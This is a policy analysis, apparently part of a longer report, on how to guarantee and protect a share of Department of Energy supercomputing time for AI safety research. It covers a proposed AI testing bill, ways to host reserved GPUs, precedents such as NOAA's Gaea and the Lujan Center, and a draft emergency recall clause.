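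A court could enforce the main clause more easily than the promise in *Lincoln*, since "not less than 5 percent" gives a judge a number to check. It is less clear who could bring the case. A team whose good proposal DOE had rejected while half the reserve was unused would have the best chance.

### A testing mandate without machines

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give DOE a large role in AI safety. The bill would require DOE to set up a program to test the most advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a system or face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

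The bill would let DOE require a developer to hand over a system's code, training data and weights. This would solve one of the hardest problems for a safety reserve, access to the strongest models. Interpretability researchers at a laboratory could then study those models if DOE let them use the material for research as well as testing.

As introduced, the bill secures no compute for the tests, because it sets no share of DOE's machines and no number of hours. The testing program would be required by law, so it could make a better case to ALCC's managers than a safety group can today. But it would still have to take hours from other users, at laboratories where a president's order already backs Genesis's requests. The program would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

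By contrast, the failed Department of Energy AI Act defined alignment research but gave DOE no power to demand a company's weights. A new bill could combine that definition with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's testing powers and a guaranteed share of machine time. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be easier to amend, because the tests it requires would need machine time anyway.

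## Separate machines, scheduling guarantees and recall rules

A law could reserve 5 percent of DOE's capacity for safety research without specifying which chips researchers would get or who could take them back. The reserve could be a separate machine that a safety agency owns and a laboratory hosts, a fixed block of nodes in a shared machine, or a share of machine time that the scheduler enforces. An agency could also rent time from a cloud company instead of using a laboratory.

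### Four ways to hold 1,000 GPUs

A cluster of 1,000 GPUs running all year supplies 8.76 million GPU-hours. If a safety agency bought the GPUs for $40,000 each, including servers and network, kept them for five years, and paid $4 million a year for electricity, storage and staff, the cluster would cost about $12 million a year. Renting the same hours at $2.50 per GPU-hour would cost about $22 million. These prices are assumptions, and long cloud contracts usually cost less per hour. But if the assumed prices are roughly right, renting is cheaper only for an agency that needs the chips less than about 55 percent of the time.

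| Arrangement | Cost of 1,000 GPUs | Idle time | Ease of seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted machine owned by a safety agency | About $12 million a year | Whatever the agency can't use | Hard for the laboratory, easier for whoever sets the agency's budget |
| Fixed partition of a shared machine | Nothing to buy, but other users lose all 8.76 million GPU-hours | Whatever safety teams can't use | Easy, but users would notice |
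| Share enforced by the scheduler | Nothing to buy, and other users lose only the hours that safety teams use | Almost none | Easiest, and hard to notice |
| Rented cloud | Up to $22 million a year | None if the agency pays by the hour | Impossible for the laboratory, but the rental ends when the money does |

To create a partition, the facility lists a set of nodes in its scheduling software and lets only safety projects run on them. On Lux, 1,000 GPUs would be 125 nodes. An AI agent could keep its node for a week without waiting behind larger jobs. A facility director could reassign the nodes in an afternoon. Researchers would know the same day, because they can normally see how many nodes their partition has.

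A scheduler guarantee gives safety research a share of the machine's time rather than particular nodes. The software tracks how much safety projects use and raises the priority of their jobs when they fall behind. Suppose they are guaranteed a quarter of a 4,000-GPU machine, averaged over 30 days, which is 720,000 GPU-hours. If they have used 200,000 by day 15, they need about 1,440 GPUs for the rest of the month, and the scheduler can free them as other jobs finish. If they have still used only 200,000 by day 27, they need over 7,000 GPUs, more than the machine has. The guarantee then fails even though no one has broken a rule, unless unused hours carry over to the next month.

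A manager can also shrink the guarantee by changing one number in the scheduler's settings. Researchers would see only that their jobs were waiting longer, which is common on busy machines. Published figures on hours delivered therefore matter more for this arrangement than for a partition.

Cloud time suits work that comes in bursts. A team could rent 3,000 GPUs for a week when a new model appears and none the next, and it could choose newer chips than Frontier's. But some of the largest sellers, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, also build AI models that safety teams would want to test. The Pentagon wants priority agreements with cloud companies for emergencies, so rented chips could also go to the military in a war. A company that will not give a laboratory its model weights is unlikely to let a safety team put them on a competitor's servers.

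### An owner outside the laboratory

Oak Ridge has long hosted another agency's computer. In 2009 DOE and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and climate agency, agreed to set up a climate-computing center there. Its first supercomputer, Gaea, arrived in 2010 with a speed of 260 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second). An upgrade later raised that to more than 1,100 teraflops, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GAEA Goes Petascale* (2012) calls the upgraded version NOAA's machine.

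The laboratory's staff buy and run the computers, and their main user is NOAA's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, which develops climate models. DOE and NOAA renewed the partnership for another five years in January 2021 (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *DOE and NOAA Extend Strategic Partnership*, 2021). The center has since installed its fifth machine, which Oak Ridge describes as dedicated to climate science.

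Gaea's users didn't have to compete with fusion or astrophysics projects through INCITE, and each new machine went to the same purpose as the last. This arrangement protects users better than a promise that names a single machine. A safety agency could copy it and have Oak Ridge's engineers do work that a small agency would struggle to do itself.

The weak point is the owner's budget. The administration's fiscal 2026 request would have eliminated all of NOAA's research laboratories, including Gaea's main user, according to a list from the Office of Senator Cantwell (2025). Congress moved to preserve NOAA's funding in January 2026, according to the fishing-industry news site Saving Seafood (2026). The 2027 request again proposed eliminating the agency's research office, according to the University of Washington's *NOAA Budget Request for FY2027 Now Available* (2026). House members objected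 at an April hearing, according to McKenzie (2026), *Lawmakers Warn Proposed NOAA Budget Cuts Would Gut Research, Undermine Forecasting*. If such a request succeeded, Oak Ridge would have a working supercomputer whose main users had lost their jobs, and other programs would quickly ask for it.

The organization that runs a machine can also change. The NSF-funded National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) has a computing center that serves about 1,500 researchers from more than 500 universities. KQ2, a Missouri television station, reported that the center would go to a third party that the government had not named. As of February 2026, officials had not made clear who would run it or when the change would happen, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026).

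The White House budget office wanted to keep the supercomputer. AIP obtained emails in which an official listed it among the NCAR functions that "can be defended" as supporting a planned initiative on energy and water. The office would keep the machine, but with a narrower justification. The same could happen to a safety machine whose owner had lost influence, and its new managers might keep only the work they could present as security or science.

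### The evaluation-center proposal

The most detailed American plan for a separate safety machine is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The plan would expand the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into CAISI+, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The existing center had about $10 million a year in mid-2025.

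The new center would evaluate the most advanced models, assess AI emergencies for the president, and do research on alignment and control. Some evaluations would require a model's weights, and holding them would make the center a target for foreign spies. The memo therefore proposes a core facility with no outside network connection, built to resist theft by a hostile government. It cites researchers at Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, who concluded that existing data centers and AI companies are not secure enough for this.

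The core would be small. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced GPUs would be enough to evaluate frontier models, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At $40,000 each, 512 GPUs would cost about $20 million, or 7 to 13 percent of the setup estimate. Most of the rest would presumably go to the building, its security and other startup costs. If 512 GPUs ran all year and were used for nothing else, they could complete about 150 of the 30,000-GPU-hour tests described earlier.

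That is plenty for a program of evaluations but not for large teams of alignment agents. Under the memo, less sensitive work would go to a second pool of compute at the national laboratories, through a formal partnership with DOE. The memo does not specify how many hours the center would get, a weakness it shares with Britain's guarantee to its AI Security Institute. A reserve would help most in the second pool, and the memo would be stronger if it included one.

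The proposed funding is better protected than the compute. The memo recommends an initial five-year authorization, a GAO review after three years, and then permanent authorization for the main functions. It also recommends a multi-year appropriation with its own budget line. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the memo by the think tank IAPS, adds that the administration should immediately set funding floors for the existing center.

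The main objection to building a center like this is its cost, which would be between $490 million and $1.05 billion over the first five years. The center would also need 80 to 150 technical staff, whom AI companies want to hire too. An agency that only wanted to run experiments on open-weight models could get 1,000 hosted GPUs for about $60 million over the same period. The center is worth its price mainly if companies agree to hand over their weights or Congress forces them to.

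### Laser shots at Livermore

Physical facilities have divided their time between weapons work and open science for much longer than AI clusters have. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore fires 192 laser beams at tiny targets to create the pressures and temperatures found in stars and nuclear explosions. NNSA funds it mainly for weapons and fusion research. Through the Discovery Science program, outside scientists use part of its time for basic research, such as recreating conditions inside Jupiter.

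The facility's scheduling works rather like a scheduler guarantee, but people operate it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Time Allocation and Experiment Scheduling* explains that the facility's user office gives each of four programs blocks of time over a six-month period, in line with their allocations, and each program fills its own blocks. Physicists studying Jupiter therefore don't have to compete with weapons designers for every shot.

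| Period | Open science | Share of the facility |
|---|---|---|
| Early plan for the years after 2010 | Not given | 10–15% of time |
| Fiscal 2015 | 44 of 356 shots | 12% |
| Fiscal 2016 | 38 of 417 shots | 9% |
| Around 2018 | About 18 days | About 8% of shot time |

The early plan comes from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Osolin (2015) gives the 2015 count, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* gives the 2016 shots by program, and the laboratory's *Discovery Science Strengthens NIF's Mission* gives the figures for around 2018. A share of shots differs slightly from a share of time because some experiments take longer to set up. Even so, the facility started within its planned range and then fell below it, although it was firing more shots.

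Low demand for open science did not cause the drop. Around 2018, more than 30 teams asked for a total of about 90 days in a year, and 11 teams got a total of 18. A technical limit on open-science shots also restricts what those teams can do, according to Gatu Johnson (2026), in notes from a meeting of the facility's users. Open-science teams therefore have time on the schedule but can't run every experiment they would like. A safety team with plenty of node-hours but no access to frontier models would be in a similar position.

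The share also depends on the weapons program's funding. In its 2020 call for proposals, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected to award 15 days but warned that it might award fewer if Congress significantly cut the laboratory's fusion program. The Laboratory for Laser Energetics at the University of Rochester expects to give about 10 percent of its Omega laser's time to basic science in fiscal 2027, also subject to the fusion budget, according to its *LBS Call for Proposals*. The laboratory says a separate program gives outside users roughly another 15 percent.

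These conditions are understandable, since a program that loses money may have to run fewer shots. But open science can lose time under them whenever the main program's budget falls, with no guarantee of more time when that budget grows. The terms of a safety reserve could allow a cut of the same percentage that everyone else takes, but they should not allow a larger one.

### How Los Alamos lost its neutron scientists

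The Lujan Neutron Scattering Center at Los Alamos fires a proton beam at a metal target to produce neutrons, which scientists use to examine the structure of materials. NNSA and the Office of Science ran it together for two decades, according to the *Notice to Lujan Center Neutron Scattering Users* (2014). The Office of Science's contribution came from its program for materials and chemistry, called Basic Energy Sciences, and made up 40 percent of the operating budget, according to LANSCE's *2014 LUG EC Onsite Meeting* (2014). (LANSCE is the accelerator complex that houses the center.)

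On 4 March 2014 the administration proposed ending that contribution. The Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal 2015, *Basic Energy Sciences*, asked instead for money to put the facility into safe storage. *Termination of Lujan Center Funding Stokes LANL Fears for LANSCE* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014) reported that the laboratory received no warning about the $10 million cut. New Mexico's members of Congress, who had helped restore its funding before, promised to fight for it again.

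DOE had a reasonable case. Its advisory committee had ranked Lujan a lower priority in 2013, and the head of Basic Energy Sciences told users that the department couldn't afford to run three neutron sources. Dehmer (2014), a senior Office of Science official, told Congress that the brighter source at Oak Ridge was working at its design specifications.

The center stayed open because NNSA still needed it. By May 2014 it was accepting proposals only from laboratory staff, for NNSA-related work, or for work that outside customers paid for (*2014 Lujan Neutron Scattering Center*, 2014). Three materials beamlines remained open, according to the slides *Enabling NNSA and DOE Missions* (Schoenberg and Chadwick, 2015). Researchers requested 571 days on them, and 240 were available. NNSA funded about half of the proposals. Los Alamos National Laboratory now describes the whole accelerator complex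 as an NNSA user facility.

The open scientists lost their share when one of two funders left and the other kept the machine running for its own purposes. The same could happen to a partition that the Commerce Department paid for on an NNSA computer, because the laboratory would have good reason to keep using the nodes after the money stopped. A hosting agreement should specify who gets the hardware if the safety agency leaves. The agency could keep the right to move its servers, sell them, or transfer them to another safety program.

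The Lujan case also suggests that a funder may drop a reserve when it can get the same service elsewhere. Basic Energy Sciences had another neutron source at Oak Ridge. A safety agency that owned a machine and also rented cloud time might one day decide it could do without the machine.

### Idle chips and borrowed time

Scientists who wait weeks for node-hours can reasonably complain when reserved chips sit idle. If safety teams used a 1,000-GPU partition 60 percent of the time, 3.5 million GPU-hours a year would go unused, worth nearly $9 million at the cloud price above.

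Part of that idle time is useful, because it lets urgent jobs start quickly. In the simplest textbook queue, a single server handles jobs that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. The average wait, measured in average job lengths, is then

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ)

where *ρ* is the fraction of time the server is busy. At 60 percent the wait is 1.5 job lengths, and at 95 percent it is 19. A partition with hundreds of nodes has much shorter waits than this, but they also climb steeply as it fills up. A team that has to test a model before its release date may get more from a short queue than from extra hours later.

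Automated alignment research should also leave less time unused, because agents can keep a list of non-urgent experiments and run them whenever nodes are free. People can check only so many results, though, and once agents reach that limit, the reserve should lend its spare nodes.

Safety nodes are lent through a queue of jobs that the scheduler is allowed to interrupt. For example, a fusion team's simulation can start on idle safety nodes. When a safety job arrives, the scheduler warns the simulation, gives it a few minutes to save its state, stops it and puts it back in the queue, then starts the safety job. The nodes are returned within minutes rather than instantly, so safety teams lose very little.

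If a recall comes with too little warning to save, borrowers lose whatever they computed since their last save. Suppose the reserve lends 400 GPUs on average and takes them all back 100 times a year, and jobs save every hour. The average loss is half an hour per GPU per recall, or 20,000 GPU-hours a year. That is 0.6 percent of the 3.5 million hours lent. Simulations that save slowly or can't restart would lose more and should stay in the ordinary queue.

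The bigger problem appears after a few years, when a Genesis team that has borrowed a million GPU-hours a year has built its plans around them. When the safety teams grow and want the hours back, the facility director has to slow down a named project with a milestone and a sponsor at DOE. The director may instead ask the safety teams to wait a quarter, which would leave them with less compute than the reserve provides on paper.

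Borrowing rules can make this less likely. DOE could refuse to count borrowed hours in any proposal or milestone, so that no project officially depends on them. It could also take back the whole reserve for one randomly chosen day each month, which would quickly reveal any team that couldn't cope without it. The facility should also publish how much it lends. If it lent out half the reserve's hours for several years, that would be fair evidence that the reserve was too big, and GAO could say so in the review it does every five years.

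### The COVID-19 computing consortium

In March 2020 Darío Gil, then director of IBM Research and now head of the Genesis Mission, proposed to Michael Kratsios at the White House that the owners of large computers pool them to study the coronavirus. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*, describe how they and others set up the consortium within a week. The president announced it on 22 March, the first proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started on 26 March.

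The members signed no formal agreement with one another, but accepted a short statement of intent to provide computers and experts free of charge, at their own risk. Scientists reviewed each proposal for likely benefit and feasibility, and a second committee matched approved projects to machines. By late 2021 the consortium had 43 members and more than 600 petaflops, and had supported over 115 projects. Gil said the members had done this "without exchange of money or contracts" (Route Fifty, 2021).

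The speed is impressive and shows that DOE can respond to a crisis without a permanent right to take a reserve's hours. Agencies and companies volunteered a great deal of compute. At an earlier stage, when the consortium had 483 petaflops, DOE estimated that its resources would have cost more than $1 billion commercially.

The consortium's informality had a drawback, though. Brase and colleagues regret that nobody connected the machines to a common accounting system, which would have recorded how much each project used. Some members kept their own counts. Berkeley Lab, which runs NERSC, gave 2.5 million node-hours on its Cori supercomputer to COVID-19 research, 1.4 million of them to consortium projects. Without a total for all members, it is hard to work out what other science lost.

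The consortium had also been running for more than 18 months when its organizers wrote their account. They judged its direct, near-term effect on the pandemic to be mixed, with the projects closest to patients doing less well than basic research. Those projects lacked good data and hospital contacts, which more computing time could not supply. A safety reserve that gave up its hours for a similar effort could lose a year and a half of work for uncertain benefits.

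Brase and colleagues recommend a standing National Strategic Computing Reserve that the government could activate in a crisis. Members would sign agreements in advance, take part in regular exercises, and receive extra capacity or payment for what they provided. The evaluation-center memo suggests coordinating with a pilot version of this reserve for AI emergencies. If DOE could draw on the reserve, there would be less reason to take computing hours from safety research.

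### A recall clause

A recall clause sets the terms on which the government can take reserved capacity for an emergency. Without one, officials would probably take the hours anyway and make up the terms afterward. A clause for DOE could read:

> (a) *Authority.* Only the Secretary of Energy may recall reserved capacity, by a signed order that names the emergency. The Secretary shall first use idle and borrowed capacity, and may not take a larger percentage of the reserve than of other programs' time on the same computer. A deadline in a research or weapons program is not an emergency. (b) *Notice.* The order takes effect 48 hours after the Secretary notifies the affected projects and the appropriations committees. The Secretary may shorten this period if waiting would endanger lives. (c) *Limit.* A recall ends after 60 days, and recalls may not total more than 60 days in any 12 months unless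 Congress extends them. When a recall ends, the facility shall restore the reserve without a further order. (d) *Replacement.* Within 180 days after the recall ends, the Department shall provide 1.25 GPU-hours for every GPU-hour taken, on chips at least as fast. These hours shall come from outside the reserve.

The secretary should hold the recall power because a facility director deals with displaced users every day and would be tempted to call a scheduling problem an emergency. The secretary isn't neutral either and is responsible for both Genesis and the nuclear weapons program, so part (a) excludes those programs' deadlines as grounds for recall. Safety teams have the fewest allies, and the equal-percentage rule keeps them from being cut first every time.

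A 48-hour notice period would be tolerable in most emergencies. The coronavirus consortium, which moved very fast, took two days to go from its first proposal to its first running project. An agent team could use the time to save its work and copy its data. If a missile attack or a spreading cyberattack required a faster response, the secretary could skip the wait but would still have to sign the order.

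Now suppose the secretary recalls 1,000 GPUs for the full 60 days. The reserve loses

1,000 × 60 × 24 = 1,440,000 GPU-hours

and DOE owes it 1.25 times as much, or 1.8 million. Spread evenly over 180 days, which is 4,320 hours, the debt comes to

1,800,000 ÷ 4,320 ≈ 417 GPUs

on top of the reserve's normal allocation. The safety teams would have 1,417 GPUs for six months in place of 1,000. On Lux the extra 417 would be about a tenth of the machine, enough for other users to notice. On Solstice it would be less than half a percent.

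The extra 25 percent makes up for the delay. On average, the reserve loses each hour on day 30 and gets it back 120 days later, on day 150. If total AI computing capacity doubles every year, it grows by 26 percent in 120 days, so returning 1.25 hours for each hour lost roughly preserves the reserve's share of the total. If capacity doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, the reserve would need about 1.6 hours back for each hour lost. Returning extra hours later can't make up for missing a test that had to happen before a model's release.

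The time limit keeps the amount of compute owed small enough to return. A 180-day recall on the same terms would require 1,250 extra GPUs for the next six months, more than doubling the reserve. A team of people probably couldn't use that much extra compute well, although a large group of AI agents might. DOE would have a strong incentive to renegotiate if it owed that much, and safety researchers would have little power to refuse.

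Repaid hours also have to be taken from someone else. When the pandemic disrupted Livermore's laser schedule in 2020, the laboratory kept its promises to open-science teams by moving some of their days into fiscal 2022. That left fewer days for the open-science teams applying in the next round. Part (d) would make DOE take the hours from Genesis, INCITE or the program that caused the emergency use.

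Sometimes that program will have no open hours to return. If NNSA used the recalled GPUs on a classified network, they might never return to open use, as happened with Venado. DOE could then repay the hours in money. At a cloud price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, 1.8 million hours would cost $4.5 million, a small sum for a weapons budget. The clause would have to authorize the payment because it would move money between accounts.

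### Whether to make allies of the other users

A safety reserve could also keep its hours by doing work that is useful to the groups most likely to take them. Genesis teams have reason to want their laboratory agents tested, and NNSA needs to know whether the models on Venado give reliable answers about plutonium. If the reserve tested such systems, scientists and weapons designers would object to losing it.

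The open-science program at the ignition facility is an encouraging precedent. Livermore's managers say that outside users bring ideas, review the laboratory's methods and become its future employees. Published results also show other countries, including adversaries, that the laboratory's scientists are good. Mark Herrmann, the facility's director at the time, said the program was "more important for us than it is for the outside folks". The program has lasted well over a decade in a weapons facility, though with a smaller share than the early plan envisaged.

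Lujan had the same advantage and lost its science funding anyway. It brought hundreds of visitors to Los Alamos each year, and the laboratory saw it as a key way to recruit young scientists. But the Office of Science provided that funding and could send its users to a better facility in Tennessee. The center's allies were at the laboratory and in New Mexico's congressional delegation, not in the office that paid. A safety reserve would likewise gain much more from the gratitude of officials who control the computing hours than from that of weapons designers.

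Useful work can also take over reserved capacity. After 2014 the Lujan center offered most of its materials beamtime to projects that served NNSA or its own laboratory. If Genesis teams could ask a safety group for tests at any time, their requests would be reasonable and have deadlines, so they could displace research that has none, such as studies of whether future models might deceive their developers. Within a few years the group could become a quality-control office for scientific software. Secrecy around defense work would also keep some results from other safety researchers.

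When DOE and NOAA renewed the Gaea agreement in 2021, they set aside up to 10 percent of the program's annual budget for projects of interest to both agencies. A safety reserve could similarly set aside up to 20 percent of its hours for tests that other users request. With 1,000 GPUs, that would be about 1.75 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 58 of the 30,000-GPU-hour tests.

Reviewers would also need to judge these projects by what they taught about AI safety in general. Under a comparable rule, Livermore's 2020 call accepts open-science proposals relevant to fusion, but reviewers judge them only on their quality as basic science. A test of an accelerator's control agent would qualify if it revealed a kind of failure that other agents might share.

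A Genesis project that wanted more testing than the 20 percent allowed could add node-hours from its own award to the reserve. The project would then have a stake in keeping the reserve's staff, queue and machine.
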